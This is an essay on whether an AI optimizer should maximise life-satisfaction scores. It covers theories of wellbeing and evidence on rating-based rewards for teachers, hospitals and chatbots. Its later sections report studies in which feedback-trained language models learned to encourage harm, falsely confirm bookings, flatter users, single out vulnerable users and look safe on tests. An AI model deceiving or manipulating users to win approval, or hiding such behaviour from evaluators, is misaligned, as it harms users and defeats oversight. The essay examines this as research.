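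Rowland therefore made Boris equally happy in both lives. Of 81 people, 73 said he should choose the real one. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought it would be safer or more pleasant. The form had no box for "it makes no difference", a serious flaw according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But participants also explained their choices, and only one of the 73 wrote that the two lives were equally good. If most people had thought the lives were equally good, they would have split more evenly between the boxes.

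A subtler problem with this version is that people give up no pleasure by choosing the real life. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that hedonism is true, and thinks that if it is false, r is 30. The real life is then worth 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 units more on average, so even this person should choose it. The answers therefore show that people think reality might matter, but not how much. Nozick's original question is better in this respect, because anyone who refuses the machine gives up a great deal of pleasure.

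Roger Crisp, himself a hedonist, compares two whole lives. In one, a person writes a great novel, makes important discoveries, and is brave, witty and loved. The other feels exactly the same but takes place in a machine. Hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good for the people living them, and most readers find this hard to believe. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply that the first person's discoveries help others, so readers may admire that life and mistake their admiration for a judgment about how good it is for the person living it.

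Two people might spend their retirement watching birds, one on a real marsh and the other on a simulated one, without ever telling anyone what they see. Anyone who thinks the first person has the better life must have a reason other than its effect on other people.

### Could a love of reality come from pleasure?

Matthew Silverstein defends hedonism by explaining where the preference for reality comes from. In his account, pleasure shapes all of our desires. People who know the truth about their health, friends and finances usually end up happier, so they come to want the truth for its own sake, even in the rare cases where it would make them less happy. Similarly, a taste for sweetness usually leads people to food that provides energy, but it also leads them to diet lemonade, which provides almost none.

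This is possible, but the evidence for it is weak. People who refuse the machine are turning down pleasure, at least as far as they can tell. To say they are really seeking pleasure, Silverstein has to appeal to a desire they aren't aware of. And even if he is right about where the preference came from, the preference could still be correct. A father may have come to love his daughter partly because she made him happy, but it doesn't follow that her life matters to him only for the pleasure it brings him.

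People may refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine partly because the thought of climbing into a tank is unpleasant, just as they put off going to the dentist. Nozick told readers to disregard this feeling, but there is no reason to think they can do so on request.

Hedonists can also reply that a choice doesn't show what is good for the chooser. Sharon Hewitt argues that people can't tell where their first reactions to such cases come from, so those reactions aren't direct evidence of what has value. Other choices support her point. Most students in the cold-water experiment chose more pain, and the American woman with an electrode for chronic pain kept stimulating herself while her life deteriorated. But if choices are a poor guide, the 68 per cent of Americans who would follow their families into a machine aren't good evidence for hedonism either.

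### Will attitudes change?

Virtual reality is much more familiar than it was in 1974, and people's answers may change as they get used to it. In Weijers's survey of 140 Americans, those more interested in the technology were more likely to accept a place in the machine. Each extra point of interest, on a scale from 1 to 7, was associated with about 37 per cent lower odds of staying out. People who had felt depressed in the past week were also more willing to enter. Weijers tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these links may be due to chance.

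In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) points to Second Life, a virtual world in which many users find meaning and fulfilment. But those users know it is virtual, and the people they meet there are real, so falling in love in Second Life is more like falling in love by letter than like being in Nozick's tank.

Most of the surveys come from English-speaking countries. An exception is a study by Kimberly Inglis (2021) at a Chinese university. It described a future where every sentient being is plugged into a machine that gives constant, heroin-like pleasure and no other experiences. Only 5.3 per cent of participants called this a good future that we should want to bring about. The result doesn't show whether Chinese students would accept Nozick's machine, which offers friendships and achievements as well as pleasure.

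### What a survey would find inside the machine

If asked how satisfied they were with their lives, people in Nozick's machine would think about their novel, their friends and their happy marriage, and sincerely answer 9 or 10. Someone whose life satisfaction rose from the UK average of 7.5 to 9.5 and stayed there for 40 years would gain 80 WELLBYs, worth just over £1 million at the Treasury's 2021 value before discounting.

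The usual survey checks would find nothing wrong with the answers of people in the machine. They would give the same answers anonymously, because they wouldn't be hiding anything. Experience sampling would show that they really did feel good from day to day, and their ratings of grey circles wouldn't have changed. Even the test of whether someone's mood still responds to their life, which separates treatment from wireheading in most cases, would give the wrong result, because a woman in the machine would be upset if a simulated friend moved away and pleased when he visited.

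People can rate only the life they believe they have. If reality matters to how well someone's life goes, an optimizer would have to check facts beyond the person's own rating, such as whether a friend they believe they have exists. If hedonism is true, that check would reveal nothing more about how well their life goes. A satisfaction score can't settle which view is right, because it would be equally high either way.

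### Asking before or asking afterwards

The surveys don't support putting people into such a life without their consent. Even in the version with the most takers, about a third of people refused. Those who accepted were judging what would be best for themselves if the machine worked perfectly, not agreeing to let someone else decide for them. Inglis's question is the closest to one about plugging everybody in, and almost everyone rejected it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a question about everyone may provoke moral objections that have nothing to do with wellbeing. That would weaken the question as a test of hedonism, but anyone with the power to plug everyone in would need to hear those objections.

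Nozick could also assume things that the builder of a real machine would have to establish. Christopher Belshaw points out that an ordinary person who suddenly seemed to rival Proust would find it odd, so the machine would have to erase much of their memory and personality to keep the experience convincing. Ben Bramble worries that the person who went in would no longer exist. It is fair to reply that Nozick means the same person to survive in his thought experiment, but someone deciding whether to plug in another human being would need better grounds for believing that the person would survive.

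This doesn't rule out letting some people enter the machine. Rowland accepts that a person whose real life was all pain and loneliness, with no prospect of escape, could be better off in the machine even if reality has value in itself. Such a person could ask to enter, so nobody would have to decide for them.

People's answers would depend heavily on when they were asked. Only 16 per cent of Weijers's students would enter Nozick's machine, but between 46 and 87 per cent of De Brigard's would stay in a machine they were already in, depending on what they learned about life outside. If an optimizer plugged people in first and asked for their approval afterwards, many would probably give it, including people who would have refused beforehand.

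## If people are sincerely satisfied, can their lives still be going badly?

People can be satisfied with a life that isn't what it seems even without a machine. Suppose Helen rates her life 9. Her husband has been having an affair for years, and she would be devastated to learn of it. Rosa also rates her life 9. Her parents took her out of school at age nine to work, and she is now often hungry and in pain, but she has never expected anything else. Both women answer honestly, in an ordinary mood, and use the scale as most people do.

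Whether sincerely satisfied people can still have lives that are going badly depends on what wellbeing is. In *Happiness and Well-Being*, Heathwood takes the central question to be which things benefit or harm a person in themselves. Money, by contrast, is probably useful only for what it brings.

### Four theories, two satisfied women

Philosophers usually divide theories of wellbeing into three families, according to the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025). Hedonists count only pleasure and pain, objective-list theorists count things such as knowledge, love and friendship, and desire theorists count getting what one wants. A fourth view, the life-satisfaction theory, holds that a life goes well if the person living it judges that it does, and is the closest to the survey question.

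| Theory | Helen, who is deceived | Rosa, who expects little |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Going well while she feels good | Going badly if pain and hunger outweigh her contentment |
| Desire theory | Worse than she thinks, because she wants a faithful husband | Going well if she wants no more than she has |
| Objective list | Worse than she thinks, because her marriage lacks honest love | Going badly, because she lacks health and education |
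| Life satisfaction | Going well | Going well |

Some versions of desire theory give different answers. If believing you have what you want is enough, Helen is doing fine. If well-being depends on what people would want with all the facts and time to think, Rosa may be doing badly.

It also matters which desires count. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined injecting someone with a drug that makes them wake every morning with an intense desire for another dose, which they can always satisfy at once. The drug gives no pleasure and, as long as the supply lasts, causes no pain. If a life goes better the more strong desires it satisfies, the injection improved this person's life. An optimizer scored on satisfied desires could raise its score by creating cravings that are easy to satisfy.

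Parfit's alternative counts only global desires, which are about one's life, or a part of it, as a whole. Few people want a life of addiction, so the addictive injection no longer seems to benefit them. Plant (2025) argues in *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?* that the life-satisfaction theory is really this kind of desire theory, because people can judge their whole life only by comparing it with how they want it to go.

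### Informed and autonomous satisfaction

L. W. Sumner, the leading defender of a life-satisfaction theory, argues in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) that satisfaction counts only if it is authentic, meaning informed and autonomous. On his view, a high self-rating does not always show that a person's life is going well.

Helen's satisfaction fails the information test because she would lose it if she knew about the affair. Sumner uses a similar case. The test requires only that more information wouldn't change her mind, not that she know everything. If news of the affair wouldn't bother her, her rating of 9 would pass, so the result still depends on what she cares about.

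Rosa is a harder case because she knows the facts of her life. For her satisfaction to be autonomous, she must have formed it without manipulation. Her parents taught her to expect what they had expected themselves, and they didn't intend to manipulate her. A doctor's daughter who grows up expecting to go to university didn't choose her standards either. If Rosa's upbringing disqualifies her judgment, it is hard to see whose judgment would count. If it doesn't, a society can make its poorest members count as well off by teaching them to expect little.

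### Adaptive preferences

Philosophers call preferences like Rosa's adaptive, because people have fitted them to what they can get. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster takes the idea from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox doesn't notice that his failure has changed his taste. Elster contrasts this with deliberately learning to want what one can have, as an injured runner might set out to enjoy swimming.

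Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. People with no hope of a better life may learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so a measure based on pleasure or satisfaction will understate how deprived they are. Sen cited a health survey from Bengal in 1944, the year after a famine began, in which widowers often complained of poor health and widows hardly ever did. He saw no reason to think the widows were healthier.

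Unlike hedonic adaptation, this needn't involve any change over time. Rosa may have answered 9 all her adult life, so a study that followed her for decades would find no fall or recovery. Her low expectations would also put her at a disadvantage when an optimizer allocated money, because at 9 she can gain at most one WELLBY a year from any project, while a discontented neighbour at 5 could gain five.

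Martha Nussbaum responds in *Women and Human Development* (2000) with a list of capabilities that governments should secure for everyone, such as bodily health and the ability to use one's mind. A capability is a real opportunity, which people remain free not to use.

Critics object that discounting contented people's judgments is paternalistic. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader argues that outsiders too easily assume that deprived women can't think for themselves. A woman who eats after her husband may know that she is hungry, and have decided that she would lose his family's support if she complained. Khader still thinks outsiders can question preferences that are bad for the people who hold them and that those people would probably give up in better conditions, but she wants outsiders to do it by talking with them.

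The charge of paternalism is strongest against overriding someone's choices. Offering Rosa a doctor and evening classes she never asked for doesn't override her choices. An official can doubt that her satisfaction rating of 9 means she needs nothing and still let her turn both down.

### Can a 4 and a 7 both be right?

Rosa's case depends on where she got her standards. Daniel Haybron argues that there is a problem even for people who chose their standards freely and know all the facts. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2020), he gives two reasons why very different scores can be equally reasonable for the same life.

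People care about many things that have no common unit. Someone with a happy marriage, a dull job and a bad back has no correct way to add them up, so they might reasonably rate their life a 4 or a 7. They also have to decide how good a life must be to satisfy them, and their values may not settle this. One person might be content with a 2 while another with the same values accepts only a 9.

The answer can therefore depend on a person's perspective without being a mistake. Haybron's examples include someone who feels highly satisfied after a funeral and dissatisfied after a school reunion, and a cancer patient who is more satisfied than before the diagnosis because he now puts more weight on gratitude. The patient may even think that he is worse off than he used to be. (Haybron also cites the old findings about the weather, which have held up badly, but this argument would apply to someone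 in a perfectly steady mood.)

Plant replies that a defender of the life-satisfaction theory can accept this. If people are the authorities on how their lives are going, they may reach an overall judgment however they like. He also notes that the endpoints of the Cantril ladder are the best and worst possible life, so the problem of what counts as "good enough" is less serious for that measure.

This may save the theory, but it makes the score a worse target. Suppose a woman could reasonably answer 4 or 7 and currently answers 4. An optimizer might raise her answer to 7 by regularly and truthfully reminding her how much worse things could be. At the Treasury's 2021 value, that would count as a gain of £39,000 a year. Sumner's conditions might not rule this out, because she would know all the facts and, on reflection, stand by her new answer. Yet she might agree with Haybron's patient that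 her life was no better.

### Does thinking so make it so?

Plant's main criticism is that the life-satisfaction theory makes wellbeing too easy to change. Someone might think one day that the only thing that matters is having studied philosophy, which they have, and decide the next day that the only thing that matters is being King of England, which they aren't. On this theory, their wellbeing falls from the maximum to the minimum, though only their opinion has changed. They could restore it by deciding that their life is going well because Paris is the capital of France. Requiring people to be informed and autonomous doesn't help, since a well-informed person could still choose an absurd standard.

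The obvious reply is that people must sincerely hold the standard by which they judge their lives, and nobody can sincerely adopt one just by wishing to. Plant answers with the case of a gay man from a deeply religious family who wants to stop believing that his relationships are wrong but can't. If his sincere belief settles the question, his life is going badly because it fails a standard he wants to be rid of, and Plant doubts that this makes him the authority on his own wellbeing. A defender could say that people are the authority on whether they are in pain, even though they can't stop it at will. But a system that had someone's attention for years might change their standard even if they couldn't change it by wishing, and they would then sincerely hold the new one.

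The theory also leaves out anyone who can't judge their life as a whole. It implies that setting fire to a dog doesn't make the dog worse off, because dogs presumably have no view of how their lives are going. The same applies to babies and some people with cognitive disabilities. Defenders could add that pleasure and pain matter too, but Plant points out that they would then have to accept that some things are good or bad for people regardless of what those people think.

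The best argument for the theory is that it lets people decide for themselves how much each part of their lives matters. A painter may be miserable for much of the week and still think her work makes her life a good one. If her misery outweighs her pleasure, a hedonist has to say she is wrong. Her own judgment can also take into account how her life changes over time, such as whether it is getting better, which a sum of her pleasure and pain at each moment would miss.

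This is a strong reason to ask the painter, but a weaker reason to think her answer is true just because she believes it. Plant compares wellbeing to height: you should believe you are tall because you are, and believing it doesn't make you taller. He still thinks life-satisfaction surveys capture something important and that researchers should use them until they find a better measure.

### Do people aim at the score themselves?

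If people try to maximise their own life satisfaction, an optimizer that maximised it would be pursuing their goal. Fleurbaey and Schwandt (2015), in *Do People Seek to Maximize Their Subjective Well-Being?*, tested whether people do this in an online survey of 2,632 Americans. They asked each person one of three kinds of wellbeing question, chosen at random, and then asked whether the person could make any change now that would raise their answer. If people also care about other things, they should easily find ways to raise their score by giving up some of those things.

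| Question | Named a change | Said at least one change would be easy | Held back because other goals mattered more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 78% | 37% | 10.6% |
| Cantril ladder | 75% | 34% | 11.7% |
| Feelings in the past week | 65% | 39% | 13.3% |

Fleurbaey and Schwandt conclude that close to 90 per cent of people seek to maximise their wellbeing as these questions measure it. This is an upper limit, because it includes everyone who didn't put another goal first, even people who said they couldn't stick to a change. In the life-satisfaction group, more than a quarter of those who saw an easy way to raise their score were passing it up because they put something else first.

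A later version of the paper, *Do People Seek To Maximize Their Subjective Well-Being –and Fail?* (Fleurbaey and Schwandt, 2016), reports that these other goals most often involved family, followed by work and money. People who put other goals first were also more satisfied, averaging 7.45 against 6.75 for the maximisers. They may have been able to make sacrifices that less fortunate people couldn't, or their earlier sacrifices may have made them more satisfied later.

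Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, asked people about specific choices, such as one between a job paying $80,000 that allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 that allowed 6. Most participants said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied. The two answers matched 83 per cent of the time across all the choices.

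Among Cornell students who expected the two jobs to affect their happiness differently, 23 per cent thought they would be happier with more sleep but would take the money, and only 1 per cent the reverse. When choosing between a career that followed their passion and a more practical one, 35 per cent would take the practical one despite expecting to be less happy. Expected happiness was the best single predictor of what people chose, but a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status also mattered.

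These findings are easier to reconcile than they look, because Benjamin and colleagues built most of their choices around a conflict, whereas Fleurbaey and Schwandt's participants had already made many of their big decisions. A student who picks the practical career may see no feasible way to change it at 50, and would then count as a maximiser.

People's choices also take in more than their own present satisfaction. A simplified version of the model in Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2021), in *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, is

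value of a choice = own wellbeing now + d × own wellbeing later + a × other people's wellbeing

where d and a are how much the person cares about the future and about others. Suppose a father could go from 8 to 9 by moving for a better job, but his daughter would fall from 8 to 6. If a is 0.8 and nothing changes later, staying is worth 8 + 0.8 × 8 = 14.4 and moving is worth 9 + 0.8 × 6 = 13.8, so he stays. An optimizer that added up both their scores would agree with him, by 16 to 15. Sacrifices like his are a reason not to maximise one person's present score, but they are compatible with maximising the total over everyone and every year.

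People have some goals that even total lifetime happiness doesn't capture. Benjamin and colleagues studied medical students who had just ranked the hospital training programmes they wanted to join. Also asking how happy they expected to be throughout their careers and in retirement explained only a little more of their rankings. Prestige, location and other factors still helped explain their choices.

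Fleurbaey and Schwandt also asked only about changes in people's lives, and the most common answers concerned health, such as exercising more. Someone who wants to get fit and thinks it will make them more satisfied hasn't agreed to let anyone lower their expectations.

### When would a maximum score count as success?

The simplest life-satisfaction theory is the only one on which a maximum score is enough, however it came about. Sumner would also require that people knew the relevant facts and that nobody had manipulated their standards, which would rule out deceiving Helen but might not help Rosa. A hedonist would want evidence that people felt good from day to day, but wouldn't mind if false beliefs were the reason. A desire theorist would check that people really had what they wanted, and most would object if the optimizer had planted those desires. An objective-list theorist would treat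 the score as, at most, evidence that people had good health, knowledge and friends, unless satisfaction was itself on the list.

On all of these views, a rise in satisfaction could be good for Rosa if it came from curing her pain. She would feel better, be healthier and have something she would surely want if she thought it possible.

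## What has happened when teachers, hospitals and AI systems were rewarded for approval?

A doctor who cured Rosa's pain would help her and probably get a high rating from her. Ratings are cheap to collect, so many American universities use them to decide whom to promote, US hospitals can earn more money if theirs are high, and AI companies can train chatbots on them. In a few cases, researchers have also measured how much people benefited, so they could check whether the highest ratings went to those who did the most good.

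### The popular calculus teacher

Comparing professors fairly is usually hard, because good students may seek out good teachers. At the US Air Force Academy, students can't choose who teaches their compulsory courses, and the registrar assigns them to classes almost at random. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used the records of 10,534 students and 421 teachers there. Everyone taking a course followed the same syllabus and sat the same exams. In mathematics, a different professor marked each exam question for all the students, so teachers could not raise their own students' results by marking generously.

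The students then had to take further courses that built on the first one. Even humanities students took Calculus II and six engineering courses. Carrell and West could therefore compare each introductory calculus teacher's student ratings with how those students did in that course and in later ones.

Teachers whose students did well in the introductory course received higher ratings, but their students did worse later on average, as did the students of higher-rated teachers. One calculus teacher ranked sixth for ratings and seventh for students' results in the course, but last for their later results. Students of less experienced teachers without a doctorate tended to do better in the introductory course and worse afterward.

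The likely explanation is that teachers saw the exams in advance and could choose how much time to spend preparing students for them. A student who can answer the exam questions has good reason to feel well taught, and can't know how well another teacher would have prepared them for the following year. Replacing the ratings with exam results would not have solved the problem, because the exam results were misleading in the same way.

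The study covers introductory calculus at one military academy, and it doesn't show that any teacher changed their methods to win better ratings. In an earlier version, Carrell and West looked across all subjects and reported a weaker finding about ratings, calling student evaluations "poor predictors" of later results. Hoffmann and Oreopoulos found that professors' ratings were related to whether students dropped a course and whether they took more courses in the same subject. If popular teachers keep students interested in a subject, that benefit couldn't appear at the academy, because the later courses were compulsory.

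### Satisfied patients

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, pays hospitals more if patients rate them higher, according to the *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings*. Doctors can earn higher ratings by listening carefully and explaining things well, but they might also earn them by agreeing to a scan or prescription the patient doesn't need.

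Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Satisfaction*, studied 51,946 American adults who took part in a national health survey between 2000 and 2007, and had data on deaths through the end of 2006 for more than 36,000 of them. The Hospitalist reports that the most satisfied quarter of patients had 12 per cent higher odds of hospital admission than the least satisfied quarter, and about 9 per cent higher spending. They were also 26 per cent more likely to die. Since 3.8 per cent of all the patients died, the risk was roughly 4.4 per cent for the most satisfied quarter and 3.5 per cent for the least satisfied.

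Serious illness could explain part of this, because very ill patients see their doctors often and may be grateful for the attention. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, and the results for admissions and spending hardly changed when they excluded people in poor health or with three or more chronic diseases. But these checks may not fully account for how ill patients were. In *Satisfied to Death*, a letter to the same journal, Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012) suggested several ways the study's methods could have produced a spurious result.

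Xu and colleagues reanalysed the same data, separating deaths that good medical care might have prevented from other deaths. If unnecessary treatment were killing satisfied patients, the extra deaths should not come mainly from causes that doctors can do little about. In results from UCLA slides, the two middle satisfaction groups did not differ significantly from the least satisfied patients for either kind of death. But the estimates for preventable deaths were too imprecise to rule out some harm.

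Other studies are more favourable to patient ratings. Tsai and colleagues found that Medicare spent $2,698 less per patient on major surgery at hospitals with higher ratings, mostly because patients needed less care after leaving and fewer were readmitted. *Elements of patient satisfaction* cites a study by Boulding and colleagues in which patients who were happier with their care and discharge planning were less likely to be readmitted within 30 days. It also notes that Fenton's most satisfied patients made fewer emergency visits. In a national sample of 10,157 people, *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction* found that healthier people were more satisfied, which is some evidence against the idea that illness explains Fenton's results. People in that sample with higher health care spending were also more satisfied.

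The evidence that pleasing patients increases deaths is therefore weak, and ratings seem to be a reasonable guide to some parts of hospital care, such as preparing people to go home. But these studies don't compare the same hospitals before and after they were paid for high ratings, so they can't show whether the reward made the ratings a worse guide. Researchers can make that comparison with AI systems, by rewarding a model for approval and seeing how its behaviour changes.

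### How a chatbot learns from ratings

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to predict text. Its developers then usually train it further on human ratings. In the usual method, described in *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), raters compare several replies to the same message and choose the one they prefer, and training makes similar replies more likely. The paper proposes that companies offer an optional mode trained for long-term wellbeing.

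In a common version, a second model learns to score replies so that

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If raters choose a flattering reply over a blunt one 73 per cent of the time, the flattering reply scores one point higher. The chatbot then learns to write replies that score highly. Whether a reply is true affects its score only if raters can tell.

Rewarding an AI system for raters' approval works well for requests such as correcting a spelling mistake, because a rater can see immediately whether the reply is right. If a woman asks whether to leave her husband, it may be years before anyone can tell whether the advice was good, and by then the company has no record of what happened to her.

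Companies can also train chatbots on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings cost the company nothing and reflect what its customers like. But users reveal a lot about themselves in their messages, whereas a chatbot usually has no information about a paid rater. Training on users' ratings can therefore teach a chatbot to adjust its replies to what each kind of user will reward.

### The bookings that never happened

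*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a model learns from users' ratings. The researchers started with a small version of Llama 3 that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the model's replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model towards the best-rated replies and away from the worst-rated ones, and they repeated this until approval stopped rising.

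The experiment used about 128,000 opening situations, which fell into four settings.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage drug use, theft or violence, and even advise on how to do it |
| Help with bookings | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Claim that it had succeeded, change the subject or discourage the trip |
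| Advice about trying something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after trying it | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly with any view, however extreme |

Before this training, the model almost always behaved well, except in some conversations about trying something harmful. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Nobody gave the model dishonest replies to copy. Its replies varied from one attempt to the next, and when a less honest one happened to earn more approval, training made similar replies more common. The same thing happened with other models, including one more than three times as large.

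Most real people in therapy would presumably not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only a few users who would. Background notes described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harm in conversations with them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the notes identified the susceptible users by some other trait.

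Some invented approval rates show why this pays:

| What the model does | Approval from the susceptible 2% | Approval from the other 98% | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 30% | 70% | 69.2% |
| Encourages everyone | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 90% | 70% | 70.4% |

Encouraging everyone would sharply lower the model's ratings, but encouraging only the susceptible users raises them by 1.2 percentage points. A company that looked only at overall approval might think the new version was slightly better.

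### When safeguards backfire

Standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (unjustified agreement with or praise of a user by an AI system) often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model did no worse on these tests than before, probably because the tests included nobody who resembled those users.

One of the two safeguards Williams and colleagues tried was mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data. In some runs, these examples made up three-quarters of the data. The added examples did little to reduce the harm, but they improved the model's test results, so the model looked safer than it was.

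They also had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, the model learned to discourage people from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Someone who then stays at home may never learn that the booking failed, whereas they would have discovered a false confirmation at the airport.

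In another test, the researchers had a model write out its reasoning before replying. When it gave harmful advice, it almost always justified the advice as good for the user's wellbeing. This reasoning may not reflect how the model arrived at its replies, but a company that relied on it to check the model would read that the model was trying to help.

The experiment's main weakness is that its users were simulated. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble and wrote the users' instructions, which led them to reward harmful replies. They call the setting about trying something harmful unrealistic because the users reported a good experience within the same conversation. The results therefore show what a model can learn if some people reward harm, but not how many people do. The researchers also tried training on conversations of up to ten exchanges, but this was too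 unstable to show whether longer conversations would make the problem worse.

Wen and colleagues trained models on ratings of the models' answers to factual and programming questions, and the training led the models to mislead the real people who checked those answers. The stakes were lower than in therapy, and the models had less information about the people rating them.

### Flattery outside the laboratory

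In April 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it was too flattering. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Anderson and colleagues point out that users complained again when a later model seemed cold, so a company that simply follows complaints may alternate between flattering and cold models.

Flattery may also affect how people treat each other. Anderson and colleagues cite a finding by Cheng and colleagues that chatbots accept users' doubtful accounts of events far more often than other people do. A later study by Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic models made people more dependent on the chatbot and less willing to act in others' interests, for example by repairing a relationship. Someone who has fallen out with his sister may like being told he was right, but he is then less likely to call her.

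Approval can also be a poor guide when the advice does no harm. Luettgau and colleagues found that people readily followed a chatbot's personal advice but got no lasting benefit from it. A company that measured success by how many people took the advice would still have judged the chatbot successful.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, compared the thumbs-up rates of different kinds of conversation. It used an AI model to find conversations that might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Examples include Claude confirming without question that someone's partner is manipulative, or drafting a confrontational message that the person sends unchanged. Severe cases were rare. In about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, roughly 1 in 1,300 could have severely distorted the user's beliefs, and roughly 1 in 6,000 their actions.

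Among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion had a higher thumbs-up rate than usual. The rate fell below the usual level when users appeared to have acted on Claude's value judgments or sent messages it had drafted, and some of these users wrote that they immediately regretted it. But users who had adopted a false belief and seemed to have acted on it still rated their conversations highly.

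The users who click these buttons may not be typical, and Anthropic could not confirm that anyone was harmed. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if people can correct a rating only after they discover the mistake. Someone who sends a cruel message soon sees the reply, while someone who wrongly believes colleagues are plotting against them may see nothing to correct.

### From a thumbs-up to a life-satisfaction score

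A thumbs-up takes one click and rates one reply, not satisfaction with a whole life. Since even a good mood barely changes life satisfaction, a compliment that earns a thumbs-up probably wouldn't change it much. Nobody seems to have trained a chatbot to raise its users' life satisfaction, and the experiment by Williams and colleagues doesn't show how far such training would raise the score, or by what methods.

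A life-satisfaction survey also gives people more time to discover mistakes. By the time a survey office calls, the traveller knows there was no ticket, and the man who fell out with his sister may have noticed that she no longer visits. But the extra time wouldn't help if a false belief lasts. Helen, whose husband is secretly having an affair, could keep rating her life a 9 for years.

The comparison does support some narrower conclusions. Approval and life satisfaction ratings both depend on what the person giving them knows, and a system rewarded for high ratings may be able to influence that person. Training can produce kinds of influence that the designers never intended, and it can harm a small group without lowering the average rating. Anyone who trained a system on life satisfaction should therefore expect to have to look for such effects, and a rising score would not be evidence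 against them.

### Are heavy users of AI less satisfied?

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) compared what Claude users said about their lives with how they used the chatbot. It surveyed 2,192 people in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September, according to a Chinese summary, 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026). About 70 per cent of those in the first survey said their lives were going well or very well, close to the figure for the general public.

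People's wellbeing had almost no relationship with how much time they spent on Claude's chat service, how many days they used it, or how many conversations they had. Even the heaviest users were not clearly worse off, though there were few of them. Heavier users of Claude Code, a programming tool, were slightly more satisfied with their lives, but they may also have had higher incomes.

How deliberately people used AI mattered more than how much they used it. The researchers asked whether using it was a considered choice and whether people felt in control of it.

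| What people rated | Correlation with deliberate use | Change by September |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 0.17 | No significant change |
| Their own capability | 0.21 | Fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5 |
| Self-knowledge | 0.36 | No significant change |
| Relationships | 0.29 | No significant change |

Some people rate themselves highly on everything, which could produce correlations like these. When Anthropic allowed for this, the links with life satisfaction and capability became weaker.

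The fall in self-rated capability was three times as large among people aged 18 to 24, at 0.27 points. A quarter of that age group said one of their skills had got worse, compared with 7 per cent of people aged 45 and over. Changes in how much people used Claude did not explain the fall. Many young people start a course or a job in September, which can make anyone feel less capable.

People who said a skill had got worse did not rate their overall capability significantly lower than others. Anthropic suggests these people may have started to count what they can do with AI as their own ability. If so, a programmer could lose the ability to write code unaided and still give herself the same rating. The researchers did not test anyone's skills, so they can't say how often this happened.

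Anthropic also measured sycophancy. In the spring, 8 per cent of women's conversations with Claude contained clearly sycophantic replies, compared with 2.6 per cent of men's. Much of this gap arose because women and men had different kinds of conversation. By September the figures had fallen to 1 per cent for women and 0.5 per cent for men, which Anthropic attributes partly to its own efforts. Users' life satisfaction did not change significantly as sycophancy fell. This is mildly reassuring, but most conversations had contained no clear sycophancy even in the spring, so any effect would have been hard to detect.

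Anthropic's study of Claude users is observational and has no comparison group of non-users. *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only 28 per cent of the original participants answered the second survey. The company also wrote its own questions, though the public health researcher Jon-Patrick Allem said it could fairly easily have used established ones. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson noted that Anthropic has an interest in the result, but said the result matched his own observations. In a separate study led by Harvard researchers, people who used AI every day were 30 per cent more likely to have moderate depression. Depressed people may turn to AI more often, so this doesn't show that AI made them depressed.

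A randomised experiment gives better evidence about cause and effect. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. They were still less lonely two weeks after they started using AI again. The participants knew how long they had to stop for, which could have affected their answers, and the effect at the end of the first two weeks was only just statistically significant (p = 0.03).

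Zhao's results and Anthropic's could both be right, though they may seem to conflict. If sociable and lonely people use AI equally often, comparing heavy users with light ones will show no difference in their relationships, even if each person would see more of other people by using AI less. More than four-fifths of Zhao's participants used AI mainly for productivity, not for company. During the two weeks without it, some asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to a chatbot. A man who gets his CV corrected in a minute has good reason to click thumbs-up, and he may not think about the friend he would otherwise have phoned.

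## Which way of raising the score would a powerful optimizer choose?

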